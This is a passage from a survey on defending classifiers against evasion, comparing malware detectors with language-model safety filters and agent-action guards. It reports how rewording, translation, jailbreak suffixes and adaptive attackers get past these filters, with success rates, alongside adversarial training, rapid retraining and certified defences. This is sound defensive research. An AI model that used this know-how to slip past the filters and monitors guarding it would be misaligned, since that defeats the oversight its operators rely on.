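Other filters seem less sensitive to ordinary rewording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 filters that check each action an AI agent proposes. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and left the action unchanged. For each general-purpose model, rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more of the verdicts than changing only the spacing did. For models built specifically for this task, the difference was 1.3 to 3.5 points.

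These figures are much lower than Pinneri and Louizos's partly because they are based on one rewording at a time. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing a verdict, a set of ten would contain at least one flip about 40% of the time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also changed only the request, not the action being judged, and did not test against an adversary either.

Translation had a larger effect. Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change beyond the spacing test rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. Consistency training on English paraphrases might therefore miss the rewordings that change verdicts most.

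*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, but trains the language model's own refusals rather than a separate filter. It pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions from public collections and trains the model to refuse both alike. Using jailbreaks instead of natural paraphrases brings the method closer to training on attacked examples, but these jailbreaks were made in advance and not designed to defeat the newly trained model.

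## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier during its training and teaching it to label the altered examples correctly. The developer repeats the attack on each updated version because earlier examples may no longer fool it. Jailbreaks collected in advance, by contrast, stay the same as the classifier changes.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss on the examples as they are. Al-Dujaili and colleagues instead minimise its average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

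$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and $S(x)$ is the set of vectors that keep every feature of $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted vector with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that give even this vector a low loss. Madry and colleagues had used the same objective for images. Al-Dujaili and colleagues alter only the malware in each batch, because people who write harmless programs don't want them flagged.

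Suppose a linear detector flags any app that scores above 0, with a weight of 2 for sending text messages and −3 for reading the calendar. A malicious app that only sends texts scores 2, so the detector flags it. Of the changes the attacker is allowed to make, also reading the calendar lowers the score most, to −1, and the app passes. Training on this altered app might raise the calendar weight to −1. The altered app would then score 1, and the detector would flag it.

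A harmless app that sends texts and reads the calendar has the same vector as the altered malware. Its score also rises from −1 to 1, so the detector now flags it. No choice of weights could separate the two apps. Adversarial training can therefore raise the false positive rate, especially when the attacker is allowed to add many features.

Computing the true inner maximum is impossible for a real detector because $S(x)$ contains too many vectors, so training has to rely on the same kinds of search that attackers use. Danskin's theorem shows that if the search finds the worst vector, a step that lowers the loss on that vector also makes progress on the min-max problem. If the search is poor, the network learns to resist only the vectors that the search finds.

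### Training against one attack and testing with another

Al-Dujaili and colleagues measured how much the choice of search matters. They trained one network normally and five others each against a different attack, then ran all five attacks on every network. Two of the attacks take gradient sign steps and then round the result, one with a fixed threshold and the other with a randomised one. The cut-off attack adds every missing feature whose derivative is large enough. The one-per-step attack and the method of Grosse and colleagues change one feature at a time. The table gives the share of malware that each network missed, including malware it missed before any alteration.

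| Trained against | No attack | Fixed rounding | Randomised rounding | Cut-off | One per step | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Cut-off | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| One per step | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
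| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Four of the five attacks evaded the normally trained network 99.7% of the time. Training with randomised rounding cut the miss rate to between 5.9% and 7.0% for every attack except the method of Grosse and colleagues, which still reached 35.0%. The network trained this way missed 5.7% of malware without any attack, so the other four attacks raised its miss rate by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

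Every hardened network resisted the attack it had trained against, but this resistance poorly predicted how it would do against other attacks. The network trained with fixed rounding missed 6.4% of malware under its own attack and 99.2% under the method of Grosse and colleagues. One-per-step training gave almost no protection against attacks other than its own.

The published formula for the one-per-step attack may explain this. At each step, the attack picks the change that looks best, which may be to remove a feature. The add-only rule then restores any original feature the attack has removed. The next step starts from the same vector and picks the same removal, so the search can get stuck. A network trained against this attack would often be given the original malware again instead of an altered version.

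Al-Dujaili and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They estimated how many distinct malware vectors each network encountered during training. The count was no higher with one-per-step training than with normal training, but it was four times as high with randomised rounding. They suggest using this count to predict robustness during training, but it is only a rough guide. Fixed rounding gave 2.6 times the count of normal training and the method of Grosse and colleagues only 1.6 times, yet the worst result was 99.2% with fixed rounding and 69.3% with the Grosse method.

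The most robust network had a false positive rate of 11.8%, compared with 8.2% for the normally trained network. Flagging more programs of every kind explains some of its robustness, but hardly explains a fall in the evasion rate from 99.7% to 7.0%. Training against the method of Grosse and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 4.3% but raised the share of unaltered malware missed to 14.0%.

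### A second test on permissions data

Podschwadt and Takabi tested adversarial training, distillation, an ensemble and random feature nullification, and only adversarial training gave significant robustness. They trained a network on their small permissions data set against gradient sign steps with fixed rounding. That attack's success rate fell from 100% to 7.8%, and the success rate of another attack, which adds features ranked by derivative, fell from 100% to 27.5%.

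Attacks that only removed features still succeeded every time, even when they chose the features at random. This follows from the min-max objective, because $S(x)$ contains no vector with a feature missing, so the network was never trained to recognise malware without its usual signs. An attack that alternated between additions and removals succeeded only 25.5% of the time, but an attacker who can remove features has no reason to alternate.

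MalGAN, which learns from a copy of the detector, succeeded 62.5% of the time against the hardened network, compared with 77.1% against the undefended one. It could add any number of features, whereas the derivative-ranking attack could add at most 25, so these results do not show that attacking through a copy is inherently better. Podschwadt and Takabi do not report how many harmless apps the hardened network flagged.

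They recommend training against several attacks at once. However, according to Podschwadt and Takabi, Grosse and colleagues found that adding more than 100 altered examples to the training data made their network easier to evade.

### The 2025 re-test

Seven years after the first of these tests, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran their attack for binary vectors against eight Android detectors trained on the same data. Two of them use adversarial training alone. AT-rFGSM follows the randomised-rounding method of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, and Li and Li's AT-MaxMA trains against a mixture of attacks.

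Four other defences keep a normally trained network and add an adversary detector, a second model that checks for signs that someone has altered the input. KDE checks for unusual activations in the network's last hidden layer, and DLA checks all of its fully connected layers. DNN+ adds an extra output class for altered inputs, and ICNN trains a separate network on the features. PAD-SMA uses adversarial training for both the malware detector and an adversary detector.

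To evade a detector with this second model, a vector has to look benign to one model and unaltered to the other. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi therefore minimised a combined objective:

$$L(\theta, x', 0) + \lambda\,\psi(x')$$

Here $L(\theta, x', 0)$ is low when the malware detector rates the altered vector $x'$ as benign, and $\psi$ is the adversary detector's suspicion score. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ to balance the two goals. The table gives the share of malware that evaded each detector within a given number of changes and the median number of changes in successful attacks. In the false positive rates, every app that the adversary detector finds suspicious counts as flagged.

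| Detector | False positives | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 5.53% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 4.28% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | 6.22% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
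| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

An adversary detector on its own added almost no protection. All four such detectors let through more than 90% of the malware within 10 changes and all of it within 20. Adversarial training helped considerably when the attacker could make only a few changes. AT-MaxMA let through 23.32% of the malware within 10 changes, about a quarter of the undefended network's rate. With no limit on changes, AT-rFGSM let through 99.45% and AT-MaxMA let through 96.62%.

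In earlier tests, PAD-SMA's accuracy stayed above 83.45% under 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on changes, so at most 16.55% of the malware evaded it. The new attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with at most 10 changes and 94.56% of the time with no limit. When the attack ignored PAD-SMA's adversary detector, it succeeded only 3.32% of the time, so testing only that version would have made the defence look far more robust than it is.

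For AT-MaxMA, too, the evasion rate depended heavily on the attack. With no limit on changes, one standard gradient attack succeeded 32.76% of the time, another 91.75%, and the new attack 96.62%. Even mimicry, which uses no gradients, succeeded 83.09% of the time. A low success rate for one gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training has worked.

The 99.45% for AT-rFGSM is higher than the 35.0% that Al-Dujaili and colleagues found for the same training method. The tests used different files, features and attacks, so the better attack may explain only part of the difference.

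The hardened detectors also flagged two to three times as many harmless apps as the undefended network. On a phone with 41 apps, the average that Arp and colleagues used, AT-MaxMA would raise about four false alarms. But flagging more apps does not by itself make a detector robust. ICNN had the highest false positive rate, and small changes evaded it exactly as often as they evaded the undefended network.

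Adversarial training raised the median number of feature changes needed to evade detection from 4 to as many as 30. But Pierazzi and colleagues found that one addition to a real app can change many features at once, so this may not hinder an attacker much. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, training a Windows malware detector on altered feature vectors barely protected it against altered files.

### Known jailbreaks and attacks made during training

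The developer of a safety filter can collect known jailbreaks, label them as harmful and add them to the training data. One example is WildGuard, whose training data includes adversarial examples, according to *Reflect-Guard* (2026). This method takes little more work than ordinary training, but it does not solve the inner maximisation problem, because nobody searches for inputs that the filter being trained gets wrong.

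*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an existing filter, Qwen3Guard, against an automated attacker. For each training prompt, the attacker tries a limited number of disguises and keeps the first one that the current filter misclassifies. The filter then trains on the disguised prompt and the original, with equal weight, and the attacker repeats the search on the updated filter.

The disguised training prompts include harmless ones as well as harmful ones. If only harmful prompts were disguised, the filter could learn to flag any strange format, whatever the prompt asked for. Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only malware, and their most robust network flagged more harmless programs. The case for altering only malware does not fully carry over to text, because people send oddly formatted but harmless prompts, whereas few developers of harmless apps add features to make them look like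 something else.

The resulting filter caught an average of 95.0% of the harmful prompts in nine benchmarks, more than any other filter in the comparison, and passed nearly all the prompts in six harmless collections. The 95.0% was measured on existing benchmarks, though, and the filter could miss a much larger share of prompts from a new attack designed to defeat it. Qi and colleagues' own attacker misled YuFeng-XGuard, an existing filter trained on fixed data, nearly every time.

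As with the malware networks, a model that resists the attacker used in its training may not resist a different one. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learns to rewrite them. The second model rewrites 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts during training. Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against the published models from *MAGIC* and a similar project, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time.

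### Model size and computing power

Larger language models classify text better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are also harder to fool, using classifiers built from two model families. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, comparing two words or passwords, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. The reported attack success rates cover only inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

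Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, one gradient-based attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on a word-length comparison task, size made no difference. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports no consistent effect of size for reward models, which score how good an answer is. Of three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the one with 3 billion was generally the most robust.

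Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

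Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. The training included attacked examples of both classes, so a spam classifier, for instance, learned to resist changes that made ordinary emails look like spam as well as changes that hid spam. This may help explain why accuracy on harmless inputs did not fall as it did in malware research. Altered text also keeps more information that the classifier can use, because an altered spam email still contains the original message in order, while the feature vector of altered malware can become identical to that of a harmless app.

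Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds of adversarial training, but they used more computing power overall because each round required more. A small amount of adversarial training still made a large difference. Attacks on the Pythia spam classifiers succeeded about half the time when they used a millionth of the computing power of the model's original training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training's computing power, attacks of the same size succeeded less than 10% of the time.

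They also compared how quickly costs rise for the attacker and the defender. Let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For Pythia on the spam task, the relationship was roughly:

$$A \propto D^{s}, \quad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The attacker had the advantage at every size tested. But attacks on larger models also took more compute overall, and if that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. The comparison concerns growth rates, not total compute. A defender trains the model once, while these attackers had to search again for every input.

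### When the attack differs from the one in training

Howe and colleagues found that training against a strong attack protected models of all sizes against a weaker one, but the reverse gave much less protection. When they trained with random tokens and tested with a gradient-based attack, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' one-per-step training failed in a similar way, because its weak search gave the network little to learn from.

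The protection gained from adversarial training also depends on where the attack text appears. In training, the attack always placed its text at the end of the input. The larger models kept most of their protection when the text appeared slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when it appeared somewhere very different. A filter can therefore learn to resist an attack in one position and still fail when the same kind of attack appears elsewhere in a prompt. Malware feature vectors do not have this problem because their features have no order.

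### Searching in hidden states

Searching over tokens is expensive, and adversarial training has to repeat the search thousands of times. Latent adversarial training avoids this by disturbing the model's activations instead of its text. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective for a classifier as:

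$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{H} \in B(H, \varepsilon)} L(f_\theta(x; \tilde{H}), y)\right]$$

Here $H$ holds the activations at one layer for the text $x$, and $B(H, \varepsilon)$ is the set of activations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on unaltered text, and the second trains it to withstand the worst disturbance within that distance. Activations are real numbers, so ordinary gradient steps work without rounding.

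As with small steps in embedding space, the perturbed activations may not correspond to any text, and a real change in wording may move the activations further than $\varepsilon$. So only attacks on real text can show how well this training works.

Even this faster search takes up about two thirds of the computation, so it roughly triples the computation needed for training. He and colleagues reduce this by searching on a smaller copy of the model. To make the copy, they score each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks by how active it is and how strongly it affects the loss, then drop the lowest-scoring quarter. The full model then trains on the disturbances found using the copy.

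They also freeze the original model and train only a small correction to its activations, which has 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Correcting only the last token's activations gave little protection. Attention, through which each token draws on earlier ones, carried disturbances from earlier tokens into the last token's representation in the next layer. Correcting a stretch of tokens worked much better, especially in the early or middle layers. Together, the changes cut computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.

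### Training on short attacks

Cost also depends on how much text the attack may add. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether training on short additions protects against long ones. They studied the language model's own refusals, not a separate filter. Training minimised:

$$\alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{utility}}$$

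The first term is low when the model refuses harmful requests that contain added attack text, and the second is low when it answers ordinary instructions well. During training, a gradient-based search produced the attack text against the current model.

Their theory uses a much simpler model, a single-layer linear transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its input. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of disturbed examples in training and testing, the part of their error bound that depends on them grows with:

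$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

Doubling the training length therefore keeps the bound about the same for attacks four times as long. The bound limits only the simple model's error, so it does not prove anything about refusals in a real language model.

To test the idea, Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training against attacks with 20 added tokens reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 added tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training with 50 added tokens. For the attack used in training, the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ correlated with the success rate on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. For two other attacks, the correlation was statistically significant on only some models.

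The protection extended unevenly to attacks that rewrite the request instead of adding text at the end. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of one such attack from 84% to 42% on Vicuna and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5. Training on 50-token suffixes did no better, with rates of 55% and 26%. A different attack stopped working after training on 20-token suffixes. Longer training examples gave more protection against the same type of attack, but did not make up for a lack of variety. The trained models also gave somewhat worse answers to ordinary instructions.

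### Retraining after a new jailbreak appears

Malware companies have long responded to new threats by updating their signatures. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for safety filters. The operator watches for successful jailbreaks and quickly retrains the filter to block similar ones, instead of trying to withstand every attack in advance.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known jailbreak strategies and Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, in front of three language models. The filter's developer saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same approach to different harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on the examples, the imitations and harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that the refusal rate did not change.

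Retraining the filter on one example per strategy cut the attack success rate for new requests using the same strategies by an average of 99.6% relative to its earlier level. For unseen variants of those strategies, the relative reduction was 93.6%.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Across seen strategies and new variants combined, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, repeated many times, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently.

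Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching patterns from the same examples. After one example of each attack, the patterns reduced known attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did considerably worse than the retrained filter on new variants. Traditional malware signatures are similar and have the same weakness.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations, which the original filter had probably not trained on. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may have partly adapted the filter to that collection, so refusals of harmless prompts could rise more on other traffic.

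The new variants are a harder test than repeats of known attacks, but the researchers defined them in advance. An attacker who knew how the operator generated imitations could look for disguises the imitations don't cover, which Peng and colleagues say needs more research. Their approach also requires the operator to notice a successful jailbreak. They assume a slower check can do this after the user has received the answer. This delay may be acceptable when a single harmful answer does little damage, but retraining the filter cannot undo a serious leak.

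## Defences that come with a proof

The only evidence for the defences described so far comes from tests against particular attacks, and several defences looked strong until someone tried a better attack. A proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. But the defender has to define that class exactly, and a real attacker can use an attack outside it.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

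A detector is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its malware score. Under the add-only rule, no attack can evade it. For a linear score the proof takes two lines. If every weight $w_s$ is at least 0 and $x'$ contains every feature of $x$, then:

$$f(x') = f(x) + \sum_{s \in x' \setminus x} w_s \ge f(x)$$

So if $f(x)$ exceeds the threshold, $f(x')$ does too, however many additions the attacker makes. Evenly spread weights, by contrast, only raise the number of additions needed to evade detection.

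A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman et al., 2018) reported that such networks cut evasion to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam. Incer Romeo and colleagues (2018) built a monotone malware detector and reported a detection rate about 13% lower, which they regarded as the trade-off for security.

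The proof fails if any step between the file and the score is not monotone. Fleshman and colleagues applied their constraint to MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes, and expected it to withstand appended content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that attacks in later studies still evaded the constrained network by appending content. The paper's own two-part detector became fully robust to added code only when both parts had non-negative weights.

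### Every robust detector has a monotone part

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) extend the idea from added features to any set of changes that an attacker can make to a file. A detector is robust to those changes if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every program that the changes can produce from it. They prove that a monotone detector is robust if none of the changes can lower the value of any feature it uses.

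Many common features fail this condition. For example, an attacker can lower the count of one system call by replacing it with an equivalent one. The combined count of both calls would stay the same, so a monotone detector could use that instead.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any robust detector can be split into a feature mapping and a monotone detector that works on the mapping's output. In principle, then, a monotone detector can match the best robust detector if it has the right mapping. But the result doesn't show how to find that mapping, which may do all the detection itself, for example by outputting the robust detector's score. The published proof assumes that an attacker's changes never lower the score, while the definition of robustness requires only that a flagged file stays flagged. The argument still works if the verdict replaces the score.

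In the experiments, monotone models were much less accurate than ordinary ones. The researchers chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of imported functions. An ordinary network ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 89.9% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a monotone network and 50% for guessing. For boosted decision trees, the figure fell from 92.3% to 76.2%.

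None of eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files evaded either monotone detector or the ordinary network, so the choice of features was enough protection in this test. The proof adds protection against attacks outside the test. When the features came instead from EMBER, a standard list of several thousand, many with values that are easy to lower, the monotone network withstood every attack on only 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network.

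Gimenez and colleagues then used 1,033 examples of altered malware to train a network to find a suitable mapping. The trained network combines features so that none of the known changes lowers the result, then passes the combinations to a monotone network. This detector ranked files correctly 93.0% of the time and withstood every attack on 96.0% of them. Its guarantee covers only changes like those in the training examples, so they call the detector empirically robust, not certified.

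### A cheaper monotone detector

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced the drawback with an Android detector called MalSets. A text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small network converts into 200 values. For each position, MalSets keeps the highest value among all the app's features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

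Suppose there were only two positions, and the permission to send texts had the values (3, 0). Adding a calendar feature with the values (1, 2) would change the maxima to (3, 2). The first maximum could not fall below 3, whatever else the attacker added. The small network needs no constraint of its own, because it processes each feature separately.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on 30 months of later apps. They tried five attacks, each of which added at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the attacks evaded a monotone detector. The white-box attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the existing non-monotone detectors. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps.

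| Design | Ordinary version | Monotone version | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's linear detector | 30.5% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
| Two-layer network of Grosse and colleagues | 37.5% | 13.1% | 64.9% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20.2% |

MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 score but still slightly outperformed the unprotected two-layer network, because its design was much better to begin with. Constraining only that network's last layer was the worst choice, because its F1 score fell to 17.5% and the white-box attack still succeeded every time.

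Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they can't count anything as evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a score. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this problem affected 32% of the malware. MalSets reduced this share to 3% by using every feature string, including ones that first appeared after training.

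The proof doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise signs of malware, a problem Herzog and colleagues leave open. This gap is serious because most of the PDF variants that evaded Hidost did not rely on additions alone.

### When more text makes a request harmless

Some early attacks on spam filters worked by adding words to the email. As Herzog and colleagues recount, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers could get past filters with words common in legitimate email. A monotone filter suits this problem because adding such words to an advertisement doesn't stop it from being an advertisement.

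Adding words to a language-model request can change its meaning. A monotone filter that flags "How do I make a bomb?" must also flag "How do I make a bath bomb?" It would also have to flag a moderation policy that quotes a forbidden request.

The problem gets worse as texts get longer. A monotone filter that flags a ten-word request has to flag every text that contains those ten words in the same order, however far apart they are. A long novel could easily contain them by chance.

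The converse that Gimenez and colleagues proved suggests a way round this. A filter could be monotone in facts about a request, such as what the user wants to make and how much detail they ask for, instead of in the request's words. But another model would have to extract those facts from text that an attacker may have disguised, and the proof would not cover mistakes at that step.

### Deleting tokens and checking what remains

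*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) keeps a limited version of the guarantee. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes up to $d$ tokens from a prompt in every permitted way and runs a safety filter on the original and on each shortened version. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose the filter flags a prompt $P$, and an attacker inserts up to $d$ tokens to hide it. One of the deletions removes exactly those tokens, so the filter receives $P$ again and flags it. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of harmful prompts altered this way as the filter catches of unaltered ones. Kumar and colleagues measured that share as 92% for Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. They tested DistilBERT on only 120 prompts,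 taken from the same collection as the training prompts.

The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. If the tokens may go anywhere and the prompt arrives with 100 tokens, covering two insertions takes:

$$\binom{100}{0} + \binom{100}{1} + \binom{100}{2} = 1 + 100 + 4950 = 5051$$

The table gives the number of calls for other cases with a prompt of the same length.

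| Where the attacker may insert tokens | Most insertions covered | Filter calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Separately, anywhere | 2 | 5,051 |
| Separately, anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
| Separately, anywhere | 6 | about 1.27 billion |

With DistilBERT as the filter, Kumar and colleagues' defence took an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 tokens. For tokens inserted separately, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six.

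Every extra call is also another chance of a false alarm. If each version of a harmless prompt had an independent 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged, checking 5,051 versions would produce a false alarm about 40% of the time. The real rate should be lower because the versions are so similar. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts, and the full method then passed at least 98% of harmless prompts in their tests. However, ChatGPT had written those prompts. Questions that are harmless only because of a word or two would be a harder test. For example, deleting "bath" from the question about bath bombs produces the request that the filter should flag.

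The certificate covers only attacks that insert tokens, and only up to a small limit. It does not cover rewording or translation, because deleting tokens cannot restore the original request.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with up to 20 tokens of attack text at the end, but it has no guarantee. They designed the attack to fool only the underlying filter, so an attack adapted to the complete defence might succeed more often.

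### Voting over random deletions

Random deletion avoids the need to check every combination. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied it to MalConv. It deletes each byte of a file with probability $p$, classifies what remains, and repeats this on the order of a thousand times. The verdict is a vote over the results.

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all of them, and the remaining bytes could equally have come from the original file. The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for the correct verdict, $\mu$, by at most $1 - p^r$. With a threshold of one half, the verdict can't change as long as:

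$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a unanimous vote would certify the detector's verdict against up to 138 changed bytes. Huang and colleagues measured a median of 137, so the typical vote was almost unanimous. On 91% of the test files, the verdict was correct and certified against up to 128 changed bytes. Deleting nearly all the bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files only from 98.9% to 96.5%. On a second data set, a deletion rate of 99% reduced accuracy to 86.9%.

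Unlike the monotone proof, this certificate covers deleted and replaced bytes as well as added ones. But 137 bytes is typically about 0.06% of a file, and most of the published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried changed far more than that. In tests, the method still had a lower attack success rate than the undefended detector for four of the six attacks, though the certificate does not guarantee this.

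The arithmetic is much less favourable for a short prompt. Certifying five changed tokens requires a deletion rate of at least 87%, even if the vote is unanimous. A filter would then have to recognise a harmful request from about 13 of every 100 tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the input, for example by length, and reports a better balance between accuracy and certified changes over a wider range of inputs.

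Changing one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, and no deletion rate solves this problem. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word. A classifier certified against one changed word must treat them alike, even if the right answers differ. For malware, a small change rarely makes a malicious file harmless, so the defender usually wants a certificate that keeps the verdict the same.

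### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success of known attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a measured probability that the attack still works. The resulting bound is more realistic, but it depends on new attacks being as fragile as those measured.

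*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses a vote over random selections of tokens. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a selection contains none of the altered tokens. The theorem guarantees the verdict if the winning class leads by more than $1 - 2\rho$ of the vote, but this condition appears too weak. If $\rho$ is one half, any lead satisfies it, yet an attacker who controls half of the selections could reduce a 60% majority to 10%. The proof seems to support a required lead of $2 - 2\rho$ instead.

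Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for guarantees in a classifier's activations. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three classifiers that they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, and drew boxes around the resulting points in the last layer. The final step of each classifier is a linear score followed by a threshold, so the lowest score in a box is easy to calculate exactly. With lower limits $l_i$, upper limits $u_i$, weights $w_i$ and an offset $b$, it is:

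$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b$$

If the lowest-scoring point in a box of activations is above the classifier's threshold, so is every other point in the box. Every set of boxes that Kezins and colleagues tried failed this test, for all three classifiers. This doesn't prove that any text evades the classifiers, because the failing points may not correspond to real texts, and the researchers could not turn them back into prompts. Even a successful certificate would cover only texts whose activations fall inside the box, and for the Llama classifier a single box contained 23% of new toxic texts.

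*C-SafeGen* (2026) checks a model's answer one claim at a time and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to guarantee a bound on the expected rate of unsafe output. Such bounds normally assume that future cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, and an attacker who searches for unusual cases breaks that assumption.

### Proofs that some filters cannot exist

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that perfect filtering is impossible in general. Their argument rests on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, so no filter could separate all harmful programs from all harmless ones. Antivirus developers have long worked under a similar limit, since Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus.

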